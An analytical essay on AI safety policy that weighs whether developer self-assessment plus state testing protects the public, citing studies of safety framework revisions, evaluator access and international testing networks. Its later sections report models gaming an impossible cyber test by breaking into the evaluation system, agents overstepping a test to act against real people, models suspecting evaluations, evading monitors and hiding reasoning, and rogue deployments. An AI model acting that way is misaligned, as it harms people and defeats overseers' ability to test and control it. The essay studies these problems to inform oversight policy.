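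The network had run three joint tests by July 2025. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. The third covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents. The EU's AI Office helped to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI names nine participants in the agent tests, and the United States is not among them.

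These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance explains how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and make results comparable. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a task and another gives it one, they may reach opposite conclusions.

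The guidance doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer should stop, and it doesn't give any institute a right to test. Members also have national aims. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American institute, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### Four premises

Suppose every country did adopt self-assessment with state testing. The case that this would protect the public has four premises:

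1. Developers test their models honestly and keep to their frameworks.
2. The tests reveal dangerous models.
3. States can check the results.
4. Bad results change what developers do.

A good state tester could make up for a careless developer, but even honest developers and skilled officials won't be enough if the tests miss the danger or nobody acts on the results.

### How well developers keep their promises

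Zhu's study is the most detailed account of how safety frameworks change. Zhu used 43 public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if, for instance, it altered a threshold, the strength of a promise or the consequence of a bad test. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own explanation of the revision would learn about the change.

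Developers explained eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Their explanations omitted 118 changes (30%) and mentioned another 134 only vaguely, so a reader could not properly identify 64% of the changes. xAI published no explanation for the other four revisions.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers' explanations failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI made its promise to keep enabling government access to its models discretionary,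 and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

The 75% figure makes the trend look worse than it is. The same revisions added 173 commitments, and if those count as changes, just under half of all changes were for the worse. Anthropic's Claude models also did much of the coding, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Zhu's proposed remedy is still sensible and would take little effort. Developers would have to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments, whereas California now requires only a justification.

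A framework's wording is also poor evidence of what a company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria but could not establish from the documents whether companies did what they promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of compliance, partly because there are no standard audits. It also cites a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

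The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, says that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the allegation, which no court has decided. The alleged breach, if it occurred, would not mean that OpenAI had faked a test. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI's results supported that rating. The first premise seems to hold better for the tests developers run than for their related promises.

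### When a model suspects a test

If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is hard to dispute that the model has that ability. OpenAI's Astra models, for example, took over AISI's hardest practice network. A test in which a model does nothing alarming is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use.

It is becoming harder to assume that models behave the same way in state tests as in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the institute's test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

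Anthropic's own audits used a narrower measure, the share of transcripts in which an investigator looking inside the model found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43%, up from 36% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Outsiders need that estimate more than the percentage, because the model's suspicion does little harm if it behaves the same either way, but if it behaves much better when it suspects a test, a clean result is very weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

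Developers hope to catch what tests miss by monitoring models in use, typically by having a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

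OpenAI's researchers expect this to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better basic training helps models reason without writing anything down, while later training can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor would catch a model, but the findings are consistent with AISI's results.

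Models also cheat on tests. UK AISI describes a cyber test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. A model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

The second premise therefore holds fairly well for abilities a model displays, but poorly for anything it might hide. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the evidence.

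### What state testers can check

Even Britain's institute, one of the most experienced state testers, has had trouble running dangerous tests safely. In August 2026 it reported that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time.

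The pause was the right decision, but OpenAI had released its Astra models by mid-September, before testing fully resumed. A country that relied on AISI's results would have had to wait for some of them or do without. Other countries therefore have reason to keep a second strong institute running, even if it repeats some of AISI's work.

Checking a developer also involves more than testing its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should examine a company's practices as well as its systems, and verify its safety claims using non-public information. Most state institutes have no right to that information. Developers have begun inviting private evaluators to work inside their companies, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

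AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Those conditions would help, but the company could still decide whom to invite. Overall, states can check more than they could in 2024, but in most countries a developer can refuse to be checked.

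### Warnings that nobody has to act on

Some test findings do change developers' decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that several developers have delayed or restricted models because of their own tests. British testers found the safeguards against biological misuse much harder to defeat in a newer model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute works with companies to strengthen these safeguards. That cooperation probably helped, though the developers might have improved the safeguards anyway.

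A warning from early 2026 had less effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the evaluation group's study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

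METR published this by June. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's warning was general, and the attack began in a test rather than in everyday internal use, so OpenAI could hardly have learned from the report which experiment to stop. But an independent evaluator with unusual access had identified roughly the right danger, and no authority was required to act on it.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, considers this the central flaw. The group's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises the argument that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody is required to act on it. That goes slightly too far, since companies sometimes act voluntarily, and European and Chinese officials can order a model off the market. But it fairly describes Britain and most American testing. France's institute advises testers with limited resources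 to ask beforehand what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

### A first step or a shared blind spot

Defenders can accept much of this and reply that shared methods make later binding rules easier, because a legislature can't sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to run. The British institute says it does not want to mandate requirements, but that the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards (UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). California's law and the EU's code are precedents for this.

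But an agreed minimum can become a limit. An early version of New York's law would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models. Legislators removed that ban, and CSIS suggests that other states moved towards California's milder law once it had passed. The trend is not inevitable, since Illinois added compulsory audits and the bills that reached Congress in November go further still. The case for an agreed minimum is good if governments treat shared tests as preparation for binding rules, but much weaker if they treat them as a substitute.

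Shared methods could also leave every country with the same blind spot. Suppose five institutes each have a one-in-five chance of missing a danger. If their methods are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000. If they use the same method and always miss it together, the chance is still one in five, and their matching results would make everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

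Real institutes fall somewhere in between, but they have many advisers in common. METR works with several leading developers, is a partner of the British institute, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so governments are right to use METR. They could reduce the danger by agreeing on how to record and report results, while designing some tests separately and keeping those secret from each other. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
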